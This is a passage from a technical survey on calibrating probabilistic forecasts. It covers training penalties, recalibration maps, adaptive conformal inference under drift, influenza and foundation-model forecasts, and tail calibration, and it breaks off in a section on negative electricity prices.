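Chung and colleagues prove that for any quantile model that is perfectly calibrated on average over a finite dataset, another model has a lower pinball loss at every level but worse calibration. In the extreme case, a model that memorizes every outcome has zero pinball loss, but each of its quantiles, even the 10% quantile, covers all of the outcomes. In their simulation, a network trained on the pinball loss began to predict distributions narrower than the true noise distribution while its test loss was still falling.

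The remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

average score + λ × (miscalibration of the training PIT values).

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the model may give up for calibration. *Enforcing Calibration in Ensemble Postprocessing* (Wilks, 2018) proposed this trade-off for the statistical corrections that meteorologists fit to weather ensembles, and illustrated it with forecasts of minimum temperature and wind speed.

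*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest penalties, the average distance |z₍ᵢ₎ − i/n| over the n sorted training PIT values. The true distribution gives uniform PIT values, so in large samples the penalty changes the best solution only if the model cannot represent that distribution.

A calibration penalty added to the CRPS during training was tested on forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. Three models turned the weather service's ensemble into a predictive distribution. With a weight of 5, the penalty reduced the miscalibration of a simple linear model by 17%, of a neural network that outputs a distribution by 41%, and of a network that generates samples by 15%. The CRPS worsened by less than 0.3% in each case. Larger weights improved the linear model's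 calibration on the training data but not on the test data. Penalties in general have this weakness because they act on the training PIT values, which can also mislead a recalibration map.

### Two penalties for neural networks

Utpala and Rai designed the first penalty aimed at probabilistic calibration of neural networks in regression. It compares the CDF of the training PIT values, R, with the uniform CDF:

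∫₀¹ (1 − R(p)) log[(1 − R(p))/(1 − p)] dp − E[Z] + ½.

The expression is never negative and equals zero only if the PIT values are uniform. Estimating it requires sorting the PIT values, which provides no usable gradient for training, so Utpala and Rai replace the sorting with a smooth approximation.

The penalty reduced the calibration error of dropout networks on all ten datasets and improved their log score on seven. It reduced the calibration error of deep ensembles on nine. On the yacht data, the dropout network's typical error rose from 3.55 to 5.50, though Utpala and Rai call the losses in point accuracy almost negligible. The table shows the dropout networks' calibration error, in percent, on six of the datasets, with the penalty and with the isotonic map, which Utpala and Rai fitted on the training data.

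| Dataset | Cases | Neither | Penalty | Map | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 506 | 45.0 | 42.6 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Concrete Strength | 1,030 | 58.8 | 35.4 | 56.3 | 30.2 |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 25.9 | 19.0 | 41.3 | 23.0 |
| Kinematics | 8,192 | 12.4 | 11.6 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Protein Structure | 45,730 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Songs | 515,345 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The penalty helped slightly on every dataset. The map removed more than 95% of the error on the three large datasets, but on the three small ones it had little effect or made the results worse.

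Chung and colleagues penalize individual quantiles using distances. Coverage is a count, so it usually stays the same when a quantile moves slightly, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to move it. If too few outcomes lie below the forecast quantile at level p, the loss is the total distance by which outcomes exceed the quantile, divided by the number of cases. If too many lie below, the loss is the total distance by which outcomes fall short of it, divided by the same number. Reducing this loss moves the quantile in the right direction until coverage is correct.

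On its own, such a loss could lead the model to issue the long-run distribution for every case, which is calibrated but uninformative. Chung and colleagues add a second term, with a weight the user chooses, that penalizes the width of the intervals only when they cover more outcomes than they should. They also train on batches of cases with similar inputs instead of random batches, which pushes the model toward calibration within groups. This reduced the average calibration error on six of the eight UCI datasets.

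On seven of the eight UCI datasets, the network trained with this combined loss had a lower calibration error than one trained with the pinball loss, and on the eighth the errors were equal. It was also better calibrated on eight of ten signals from a nuclear fusion experiment, where each forecast used 468 inputs. But its pinball loss was higher on all eight UCI datasets. On Concrete Strength, for example, its calibration error was 5.6 points instead of 9.3, while its pinball loss was about 0.12 instead of 0.08. Like the map, the penalty can improve average calibration while making forecasts less accurate.

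### A comparison on 57 datasets

Because these studies used different models and data, they could not settle whether a map or a penalty works better. Dheur and Ben Taieb compared the two approaches in their 2023 study of 57 datasets. They used 65% of each dataset for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, 15% for the map and 10% for testing, and averaged over five random splits. Three kinds of network provided the forecasts:

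- a mixture of three normal distributions, trained on the log score
- the same mixture, trained on the CRPS
- a set of 64 quantiles, trained on the pinball loss

They first tested whether the networks needed correction. For the mixture trained on the log score, a test that allows for 57 comparisons rejected calibration on 11 datasets. That count may be too low, because the paper also reports a p-value of zero for most datasets, which would imply many more rejections. The size of the calibration error varied greatly between datasets.

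After correction, the maps gave significantly better average calibration than the penalties for all three networks, in line with the rank guarantee of conformal prediction. Even maps fitted on the training data tended to calibrate better than the penalties, though not as well as maps fitted on held-out cases.

The ranking was different for the CRPS. For the mixture trained on the log score, the penalties improved calibration without a noticeable loss in CRPS, log score or sharpness, while the maps made the CRPS worse. Part of the penalties' advantage comes from the study's design, because Dheur and Ben Taieb chose each penalty's weight to give the best calibration on the validation data without raising the CRPS by more than 10%, and set no such limit for the maps. The difference was smaller for the mixture trained on the CRPS. For the quantile network, a conformal correction beat the penalties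 on both calibration and CRPS.

Using a penalty together with a map did not significantly improve calibration over the map alone, and it tended to worsen the CRPS and the log score. A map fitted on held-out data already removes most of the average miscalibration, so adding the penalty does little except reduce accuracy. Utpala and Rai found that the penalty did improve on the map alone, but they fitted the map on training data, which left errors for the penalty to reduce.

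### Smoothing the map

The log score depended heavily on the shape of the map. It was infinite with the plain empirical CDF. Linear interpolation, the map used in the 1980s, raised it substantially, as the penalty of 0.42 per case would suggest. Dheur and Ben Taieb's kernel map improved calibration without a large increase in the log score, but it worsened the CRPS more than the other maps did when the network had been trained on the CRPS.

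The 2023 kernel map used curves of a fixed width and let some probability spill below 0 and above 1, the same edge problem that Diebold and colleagues had met in the 1990s. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) narrows the curves in proportion to N^(−1/5) as the number of PIT values N grows. It also reflects any density outside the range back inside, so density at −0.01 moves to 0.01. This reflected map gave a significantly better log score than cutting off the excess and rescaling the rest.

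### Training the model through the map

The main proposal of the 2024 paper is to make the map part of training. Ordinarily, a forecaster trains the model to give the best score without the map and then applies the map anyway. Quantile recalibration training instead minimizes the log score of the corrected forecast:

1. Compute the PIT values for a batch of 512 training cases.
2. Estimate their density r with the smooth, reflected map.
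3. Compute the average of −log f(y) − log r(z) over the batch, and change the network's weights to reduce it. The calculation accounts for the effect of the weights on the map as well as on the forecasts.
4. After training, fit a final map on a separate calibration set, which restores approximately the usual guarantee of average coverage.

As derived at the start of this section, the quantity in step 3 is the original model's log score minus the divergence of its PIT values from uniform. A penalty of the kind Utpala and Rai use adds a measure of that divergence, so the two methods push the original model in opposite directions. Training through the map can leave the original forecasts less calibrated than before. This does no harm as long as users see only the corrected forecasts, whose log score the training improves. In Dheur and Ben Taieb's examples, the original model's log score was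 worse than with ordinary training, and the corrected model's was better.

The method suits models whose predictive distributions have the wrong shape. A network that outputs one normal distribution can model just the changes in center and width from case to case, while the map corrects the shape. Diebold and colleagues had proposed the same approach for stock returns. The gains in log score were largest for networks that output one normal distribution. With a flexible mixture of ten normal distributions, the method beat ordinary training on only slightly more than half of the datasets, and the difference was not significant.

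For the main comparison, Dheur and Ben Taieb used the mixture of three normal distributions and their 2023 datasets, leaving out 13 in which ten values account for more than half of the outcomes. They also trained the ordinary network without a map on the calibration cases, so that every method used the same amount of data.

| Method | Log score | Average calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no map | Reference | Reference | Reference |
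| Ordinary training, then map | Similar | Better | No significant difference |
| Training through the map, then final map | Significantly better | Better | No significant difference |

The new method also had a significantly better log score than a penalty followed by a map. All methods that ended with a map were about equally well calibrated.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the final map by withholding the calibration cases from the ordinary network, so that both versions used the same trained model. Dheur and Ben Taieb report that the smooth map never worsened the log score and sometimes improved it notably. The first comparison, in which the ordinary network also trained on those cases, is the relevant one for a forecaster deciding how to use limited data. In that comparison, the map helped ordinary networks mainly by improving their calibration.

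The full method had significantly better log scores than each of three simplified versions. The first computed the map once, before training, and kept it fixed. The second updated the map at every step but ignored its effect when adjusting the weights. The third replaced the PIT values in the map with freely learned numbers. These results suggest that neither a better starting point nor a more flexible distribution explains the gain. The full method nearly doubled the time per batch because it compares every PIT value in a batch with every other.

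The gain in log score calls for some caution because CRPS did not improve. Many regression datasets contain repeated outcome values. In the wine data, for instance, the outcome is a quality rating with only seven distinct values. A model can lower its log score on such data almost without limit by placing a narrow spike of density on each value, even if it gets no better at predicting which value will occur. On the datasets with the most repetition, training through the map tended to improve the log score and worsen the CRPS. The main comparison leaves out the 13 most extreme datasets, but in 44 of the full 57, more than half of the outcomes appear at least twice.

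## Time series and changing conditions, 2021–2026

Dheur and Ben Taieb drew their calibration and test cases at random from the same dataset. A forecaster of next week's sales or infections cannot do this, because all the calibration cases come from the past. The recalibration map helps only if future errors resemble past ones, as Keiller and Littlewood assumed for software failures.

### How past errors mislead

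Drift is a change in a model's errors over time. It may occur because conditions change, as when a calm market turns turbulent, or because forecasters revise their methods. In the second case, forecasters can run the current model on past data and fit the map to those retrospective forecasts. This works only if the model was not trained on the outcomes it predicts.

Some forecast errors recur at the same stage of each season. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, by Aaron Rumack, Ryan Tibshirani and Roni Rosenfeld, describes some influenza forecasters that predict too little change from one week to the next. Their PIT values are too high while an epidemic grows and too low after it peaks, so the PIT histogram for the whole season is high at both ends, as it would be if the forecasts were too narrow. A map fitted to the whole season therefore widens every forecast, when it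 should move the forecasts up before the peak and down afterward.

Dependence between neighboring forecasts makes the map noisier. Suppose a perfect forecaster predicts infections four weeks ahead and issues a new forecast every week. Consecutive forecasts share three weeks of unforeseen events, so a surprise in those weeks affects both PIT values. If the correlation between neighboring hits and misses is 0.5 and halves with each further step, 300 forecasts are only as informative as 100 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.8 with each further step, they are only as informative as about 33. The estimated map still converges to the correct one as data accumulate, provided the errors do not drift, but the exact finite-sample guarantee from the rank argument no longer holds.

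Errors can also differ by horizon, the number of steps between the forecast and the outcome. A model that predicts each of the next 48 hours produces 48 distributions, and these may be too wide for the first few hours and too narrow for the last few.

### Recent data or plentiful data

The usual response to drift is to fit the map to a rolling window of the most recent PIT values. A shorter window keeps the map more current but makes it noisier.

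A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that the share of outcomes below a model's 90% quantile changes by δ per day. A forecaster estimates it from the last w days. If the days are independent, the estimate has a variance of about 0.09/w. The average observation is w/2 days old, so the estimate also has a bias of δw/2. The expected squared error is

0.09/w + (δw/2)²,

which is smallest when w = (0.18/δ²)^(1/3). If coverage drifts by one percentage point every 100 days, the best window is about 262 days, and the typical error is 2.3 points. If it drifts ten times as fast, the best window is about 56 days and the typical error is 4.9 points. No window length makes the error small when conditions change quickly.

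Exponential weighting avoids a sharp cutoff. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the whole map by

Rₜ(p) = λRₜ₋₁(p) + (1 − λ) × (1 if Zₜ ≤ p, otherwise 0),

where Zₜ is the newest PIT value and λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.99, the map is about as precise as one fitted to 199 equally weighted cases. Rumack and colleagues recommend training on recent forecasts when the PIT distribution changes slowly, and note that this has worked for COVID-19 forecasts.

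### Adjusting the level after every miss

A rolling map is still only an estimate from past errors, and the forecaster may find that the corrected intervals also miss too often. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use those misses as feedback. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and αₜ the miss rate that the forecaster requests from the conformal procedure at time t. After each outcome, the forecaster sets

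αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls the speed of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The level stays put on average when one outcome in ten is a miss.

This rule gives the right long-run coverage for any sequence of outcomes. If αₜ falls below 0, the procedure issues an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. The level can therefore never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

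αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses) at t = T.

Since the left side is bounded, the average miss rate must approach α. Gibbs and Candès show that the two differ by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT), or 181/T in this example. This bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and falls to one point after 18,100.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it ensures coverage only on average over the data stream. A forecaster could meet a 90% target by issuing an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

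Recovery from a sudden shift can be slow. Suppose after a shift the forecaster must request a 5% miss rate to obtain 10%. In an idealized calculation by Gibbs and Candès that ignores random variation, the miss rate starts at 14.7%, and the excess over 10% halves about every 146 steps with a step size γ of 0.005. A larger γ speeds recovery but makes the interval width fluctuate more. In theory, the best γ grows with the square root of the size of the shifts, which a forecaster seldom knows in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) therefore combines several step sizes.

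Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, measured by squared daily returns. They refitted a standard volatility model every day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, and set 90% intervals from the model's relative errors over the same window. They compared a fixed α = 0.1 with the adaptive α, measuring coverage over 500-day periods. Even with the rolling window, the fixed version's coverage drifted far from 90% at times, and its intervals failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. On the four stocks they highlight, the adaptive version's coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if misses were random and independent. They chose those four out of 12 because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version performed well on all 12.

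The method tracks one interval at a time, while a recalibration map corrects a whole distribution. A forecaster could run a separate update for each quantile, but the rule doesn't prevent the adjusted quantiles from crossing.

### Coverage within a single day

Power grid operators plan day by day, so coverage over 500 days may be of little use to them. *Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) describes wind power forecasts whose 90% intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 time steps but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows.

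Adding up the adaptive updates over a window of w steps shows why the long-run guarantee does not prevent this:

target coverage − coverage in the window = (α at the start − α at the end)/(γw).

If 11 of a day's 24 outcomes fall outside their intervals, coverage that day is 36 points below the target. With γ = 0.005, the requested miss rate falls only from 10% to 5.7% over the day. That is still well above zero, so such a day doesn't violate the guarantee.

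Sanchela and Anand change the update so that it responds more strongly to clustered misses. They use a weighted average of past misses instead of only the latest outcome. A miss gets more weight if it is recent and if coverage in the 24 steps up to it was far below target.

In a simulation, the noise in a time series abruptly more than doubled. Over the first 180 steps after three such shifts, the original adaptive method covered 70% to 72% of outcomes and the new one covered 86%. The new method's intervals had to be 26% to 38% wider.

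The evidence from nine wind, solar and hydropower datasets is weaker. With one type of neural network, the share of 24-step windows that reached 90% coverage was 54% to 68% for the original method and 59% to 80% for the new one. But a window reaches 90% only if it has at most two misses, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with independent misses would reach it in only 56% of windows. The new method's intervals were 4% to 57% wider and covered 90% to 94% of outcomes overall. A forecaster with independent misses and 93% coverage would reach 90% in 77% of windows, so much of the reported gain could come from average coverage above the target.

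### Recalibrating influenza forecasts

Influenza returns every winter, so a forecaster can draw plentiful, relevant data from the same weeks in other years. Rumack and colleagues tested this on 27 forecasting models from the FluSight Network, a group that took part in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's annual influenza forecasting challenge. Each model had forecasts for nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19, for ten US regions and the whole country. The four short-term targets are the percentage of doctors' visits that involve influenza-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The three seasonal targets are the start of the season, the peak week and the height of the peak.

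To correct a forecast for week 6, the researchers took PIT values from weeks 3 to 9 of the other seasons, in all 11 locations. With eight other seasons, this gives up to 616 values, although the locations share epidemics and are not independent. The corrected density is a weighted average of three versions:

- a correction based on a smoothed empirical CDF of the PIT values
- a correction based on a fitted beta distribution
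- the original forecast, which limits overfitting

They chose the weights with the best log score in the seasons not being tested. For this step, they recomputed each map without data from the season it corrected.

For the short-term targets, recalibration improved the average log score of nearly every model. The average gain across models was about as large as the gain from shortening the forecast horizon by one week. The improvement in log score closely matched the reduction in PIT miscalibration, as the theory predicts. The PIT values became almost uniform for all but two very similar models, which had scored worse than a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability.

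Recalibration also improved the network's combined forecast, a weighted average of all 27 models, by about as much as shortening the lead time by two days. Recalibrating the average worked better than averaging recalibrated forecasts, which fits the earlier result that averages of calibrated forecasts are too wide.

Recalibration improved forecasts of the seasonal targets on average, but it made about a quarter of the models worse. Near the end of a season the peak has already passed, so models assign the correct answer a probability close to 1. With forecasts in discrete bins, the PIT value is then about 0.5. Many such values make the forecasts look too wide, so the map wrongly narrows forecasts made while the peak was still uncertain.

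The beta correction improved the average score with two training seasons (about 150 PIT values), while the smoothed empirical CDF needed four (about 300). The test was favorable because each model used the same method in all nine seasons, and because the maps for early seasons drew on data from later ones, which a forecaster working in real time would not have. Rumack and colleagues warn that a forecaster with little data may not notice that the PIT distribution has changed, and may apply a correction that makes the forecasts worse.

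### Foundation models before recalibration

Time series foundation models forecast a new series without being fitted to it. Developers train one large neural network on many series from different fields, and users give it the recent history of the new series. The model has no record of its errors on that series, so the accuracy of its stated probabilities depends on how well its training carries over.

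In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on six datasets and compared them with ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and N-BEATS, a neural network, both fitted to each dataset. They measured the average gap between nominal and empirical coverage at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, for forecasts up to 64 steps ahead.

| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
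|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly product and place reviews | 1.2–1.5 points | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Daily shop sales | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Daily crime reports | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Monthly patents | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

The foundation models' predictive distributions were not consistently too narrow or too wide. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train them on the pinball loss, which rewards accurate quantiles. The two fitted methods usually produced distributions that were too wide. On patents, however, every method's distributions were too narrow.

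Forecasts 256 steps ahead were worse. Many models can forecast only a limited number of steps at a time, so to go further they must treat their own forecasts as data. Every model that did this produced forecasts that were too narrow. Sampling 100 possible paths and extending each one gave better calibration than extending one path for each quantile, and two models that could forecast all 256 steps directly tended to do better still. Adler and colleagues left the effect of drift to future work. Their measure pools all horizons, so errors at different steps can cancel.

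### Errors that cancel across the horizon

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* examines how calibration errors can cancel out in the forecasts of 14 models. It uses 55 dataset configurations, each a dataset at a particular time resolution, from a benchmark that includes energy, traffic, weather, finance and health data. It computes three versions of the average coverage gap. The pooled error combines all forecast steps. The horizon-wise error measures the gap at each step and then averages the results. The quantile-conditioned error also groups the forecasts at each step by the value of the predicted quantile, so it detects errors that differ between high and low forecasts.

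Averaged over the models, the pooled error was 6.9 points, the horizon-wise error 9.7 and the quantile-conditioned error 13.1. Part of the quantile-conditioned error is noise, because the researchers estimated and evaluated the grouping on the same forecasts. The difference between the pooled and horizon-wise errors, which they call the horizon gap, was statistically significant in 82% of the model–dataset pairs they could test.

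For hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the model Moirai-Small had a pooled error of only 0.8 points but a horizon-wise error of 9.8. Its coverage rose and fell with the hour of the day, and errors of up to 38 points canceled out over the 48-hour forecast. Across 21 configurations, the horizon gap grew with forecast length, from 1.7 points for forecasts averaging 49 steps to 4.7 points for those averaging 737.

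### Why one map cannot remove the gap

The study proves that a single map can reduce the pooled error to zero if pooled coverage changes continuously with the quantile level. It also proves that no single map can reduce the horizon-wise error below half the original horizon gap.

The proof needs only arithmetic. Take one quantile level and H forecast steps. Let S⁺ be the total coverage error at steps that cover too much, and S⁻ the total at steps that cover too little. The horizon-wise error is (S⁺ + S⁻)/H. In the pooled error the two kinds offset each other, which leaves |S⁺ − S⁻|/H. The horizon gap is the difference:

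gap = 2 × min(S⁺, S⁻)/H.

A single map replaces a given quantile level with the same new level at every step. If the new level is higher, coverage cannot fall at any step, so the steps that covered too much still have a total error of at least S⁺. If it is lower, the steps that covered too little still have a total error of at least S⁻. Either way, the horizon-wise error is at least min(S⁺, S⁻)/H, which is half the gap. Averaging over the quantile levels gives the general result.

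For example, suppose a 90% quantile covers 95% of outcomes one day ahead and 81% seven days ahead. The pooled coverage is 88%, so the pooled error is 2 points, the horizon-wise error is 7 and the gap between them is 5. No map can bring the horizon-wise error below 2.5 points. A map that raises coverage by 2 points at both horizons gives 97% and 83%. This reduces the pooled error to zero, but the horizon-wise error is still 7 points, so the gap grows from 5 to 7.

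The study also gives a case that reaches the lower limit, in which the map changes coverage at only one of the two horizons. Usually the map changes coverage at both, so the remaining error is larger.

### Recalibrating 14 foundation models

The recalibration tests used the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows, each window being one forecast of all the steps ahead. The researchers fitted an isotonic map to the earliest 20% of each series' windows and tested it on the rest. Eleven configurations had only one window per series, so for those they fitted the map to 20% of the series instead. For comparison, they repeated the test with calibration windows drawn at random from the whole period.

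| Error | Change, map from earliest 20% | Change, map from random 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −37% | −67% |
| Horizon-wise | −19% | −35% |
| Quantile-conditioned | −15% | −24% |

After recalibration, the horizon-wise error fell in 62% of model–dataset pairs with the chronological split and 80% with the random split. With the random split, the map is fitted on windows from the same period as the test data, which no forecaster can do in practice. Studies that split time series at random can therefore make recalibration look much more effective than it would be in use.

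The horizon gap grew by 24% with the chronological split, for the reason shown in the example. On the Seattle traffic data, the map raised Moirai-Small's horizon-wise error on the later windows from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Three other ways of fitting a single map gave similar results because they all estimate the same coverage curve.

The benefit varied widely between models. The original errors below are averages over all 55 configurations, and the changes are for the chronological split.

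| Model | Original pooled error | Change in pooled error | Change in horizon-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 points | −58% | −39% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | −62% | −39% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | −51% | −29% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | −40% | −17% |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | −12% | −4% |
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | −12% | −1% |
| Moirai-Small | 5.3 | −9% | −4% |

Recalibration removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error of Sundial, TimesFM and the two Chronos-T5 models, because most of that error was common to all their forecasts. Sundial's 80% intervals, for instance, contained 40% of outcomes. Recalibration removed only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models, which started with less shared error. Their errors also depended more on the predicted value, which a single map cannot take into account.

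Two examples show this dependence. When Moirai-Small predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted slow traffic, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both models' forecasts were too extreme, like those of the overreacting forecaster described earlier, and recalibration removed almost none of this error.

A separate map for each forecast step would avoid the lower limit, but each map would have less calibration data. With 50 windows, the earliest fifth provides about ten PIT values per step. If these values are independent, the coverage estimate at the 90% level has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, about as large as the average horizon-wise error the maps would have to correct.

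## Extreme outcomes and several outcomes at once, 2024–2026

Errors at different forecast steps can cancel in a pooled record, and so can errors on ordinary and extreme outcomes. Floods and price crashes cause much of the damage that people use forecasts to avoid, but they supply few of the PIT values used to learn the map.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* gives a simple example in which forecasts have uniform PIT values but overstate the probability of extremes. Suppose a river's level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 meter above a reference mark. On half of all days the forecaster spreads the probability evenly from −1 to 1 meter, and on the other half from 0 to 2 meters. The low forecasts produce PIT values between 0.5 and 1, and the high forecasts produce values between 0 and 0.5. Together the values are exactly uniform, so the recalibration map changes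 nothing. But the average forecast probability of a level above 0.9 meters is 30%, while the true probability is 10%. Above 0.99 meters, the forecast average is 25.5% and the true probability is 1%.

Proper scores are little help in finding errors in a forecast's tail. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

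### Judging forecasts of extremes

Evaluating forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred penalizes good forecasters, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that outcomes always follow N(0,1) and that an extreme is anything above 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. A perfect forecaster's PIT values on the extreme days all lie above 0.95, so the forecasts look much too low. A forecaster who issues N(2,1) every day has a median PIT value of 0.48 on those days and an average log score of 0.99, compared with 3.12 for the perfect forecaster (lower is better). This forecaster scores better on the extreme days despite giving a 64% chance, every day, to an event that happens one day in 20.

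The remedy is to condition the forecast on the extreme as well as the outcome. For a threshold t and an outcome Y above it, the conditional PIT value is

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

For an outcome Y above a threshold t, the conditional PIT value Z = (F(Y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)) is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast F that lies above t. If Y follows F, Z is the CDF of outcomes above t evaluated at Y, so it is uniform by the probability integral transform. Conditional PIT values near 1 mean that extremes, when they occur, are more severe than the forecast implied.

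Conditional PIT values do not show whether the forecaster predicts extremes at the right rate. Multiplying every forecast probability above t by eight keeps the shape of the tail, so Z stays uniform. A separate occurrence check compares the number of outcomes above t with the sum of the forecast probabilities 1 − F(t).

The occurrence check is also not enough on its own. Suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution whose rate varies from day to day, and the forecaster issues an exponential distribution whose rate is drawn independently in the same way. The average forecast probability of exceeding a threshold is then correct for every threshold. But very large outcomes come mostly from days with a low rate, which the forecaster cannot identify, so the conditional PIT values concentrate near 1 as the threshold rises.

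A forecast is tail calibrated if it passes both checks as the threshold approaches the largest possible outcome. In practice, forecasters choose a fixed, high threshold and plot

Rₜ(u) = (number of outcomes above t with Z ≤ u) / (sum of forecast probabilities of exceeding t),

which should equal u. The average distance of this curve from the diagonal, the tail error, combines both kinds of mistake.

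Auto-calibration implies tail calibration. Probabilistic calibration does not, and a forecast can also be tail calibrated while its PIT values are far from uniform.

### Rain and wind

The same study applied these checks to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rainfall at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Two statistical models turned a 51-member weather ensemble into a predictive distribution, one logistic and the other generalized extreme value, which has a heavier tail. Both had nearly uniform PIT values, and the logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better, but their tail was much too light above 10 and 15 mm. The generalized extreme value model was much better calibrated there, though a test at 10 mm still rejected uniformity of its conditional PIT values (p = 0.01). The tests treat nearby stations as independent, which overstates the evidence.

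Wessel and colleagues found the same pattern in their British wind speed forecasts, where they defined extremes as speeds above 12.5 meters per second. They trained one type of neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some had well-calibrated tails and others had severely miscalibrated ones. Choosing among these networks by CRPS therefore leaves tail calibration to chance.

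Training with an added CRPS term that counts only the region above the threshold cut tail error by 45% to 49% in all three models and worsened the ordinary CRPS by less than 0.2%. Penalizing tail error directly cut it by 65% in the linear model, but almost tripled that model's overall calibration error and worsened its CRPS by 5%. In the networks that output a distribution, the direct penalty cut tail error by only 2%.

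### A separate map for each range of outcomes

Wessel and Allen correct the tail after training. Their outcome-conditional recalibration has four steps:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into ranges, such as negative and non-negative prices.
2. For each range, compute the conditional PIT values of the past outcomes that fell in it, and fit an ordinary recalibration map to them.
3. Multiply each forecast's probability for a range by a constant for that range, then rescale so that the forecast's probabilities add up to 1. Choose the constants so that the average probability of each range matches how often outcomes fell in it.
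4. Join the corrected pieces into one CDF.

The constants in step 3 affect each other through the rescaling, so an algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until all the averages match.

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of a negative electricity price and a 4% chance of a price of −20 euros or lower. If the constant is 1.5 for negative prices and 1 for the rest, the chance of a negative price rises from 10% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.90) = 14.3%. The conditional PIT value at −20 euros is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. If only 20% of past negative prices had a conditional PIT value of 0.4 or less, the chance of a price of −20 euros or lower falls from 4% to 0.143 × 0.2 = 2.9%.

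No single map R could do this for all forecasts. Zero euros lies at the 10% level of this forecast but might lie at the 2% level of another, so the same level can need different corrections in different forecasts. The joined CDF covers every range, so the forecaster doesn't have to know in advance which one the outcome will fall in.

Wessel and Allen tested the method on ten benchmark datasets, using five ranges that each held a fifth of the outcomes. The table gives results for linear regression on six of the datasets, with all maps fitted on held-out cases. Errors are sums of squared gaps, as in the earlier comparison of these datasets, multiplied by 100. Errors within ranges are calculated from conditional PIT values and averaged over the five ranges.

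| Dataset | Within ranges: uncorrected | Within ranges: ordinary map | Within ranges: separate maps | Overall: ordinary map | Overall: separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 32.19 | 30.45 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| elevators | 26.56 | 18.77 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| energy | 29.13 | 26.12 | 6.36 | 1.45 | 2.71 |
| kinematics | 0.33 | 1.28 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1.03 |
| protein | 44.52 | 32.42 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
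| superconductivity | 49.79 | 49.95 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

On the superconductivity data, the ordinary map left the typical gap within a range at about 23 percentage points, while separate maps reduced it to about 2. On the kinematics data, where the model was already calibrated within ranges, the ordinary map worsened that calibration.

Separate maps don't guarantee overall calibration, and the ordinary map was better calibrated overall in all six rows. Applying an ordinary map after the separate ones removes most of this gap. On the bank data, this reduced the overall error from 1.17 to 0.21 but raised the error within ranges from 0.69 to 1.64.

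The benefit depends on choosing the right ranges. Wessel and Allen also measured errors in ranges bounded by the 50%, 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles of the outcomes. Maps fitted to five equal ranges had an error of 0.155 there, compared with 0.226 for the ordinary map. Kuleshov and Deshpande's density estimation method, which does not use ranges, had an error of 0.119. A forecaster concerned with the top 1% of outcomes should therefore put a boundary at the 99% quantile, if enough past cases lie above it.

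### Negative electricity prices

Wholesale electricity prices can fall below zero when generation exceeds demand. German prices were negative in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020, and in about 3.4% of hours in 2020. Wessel and Allen recalibrated a neural network's day-ahead forecasts for every hour of 2019 and 2020. They refitted the maps each week on the network's forecasts from the previous 182 days, using one range for negative prices and four for the rest.

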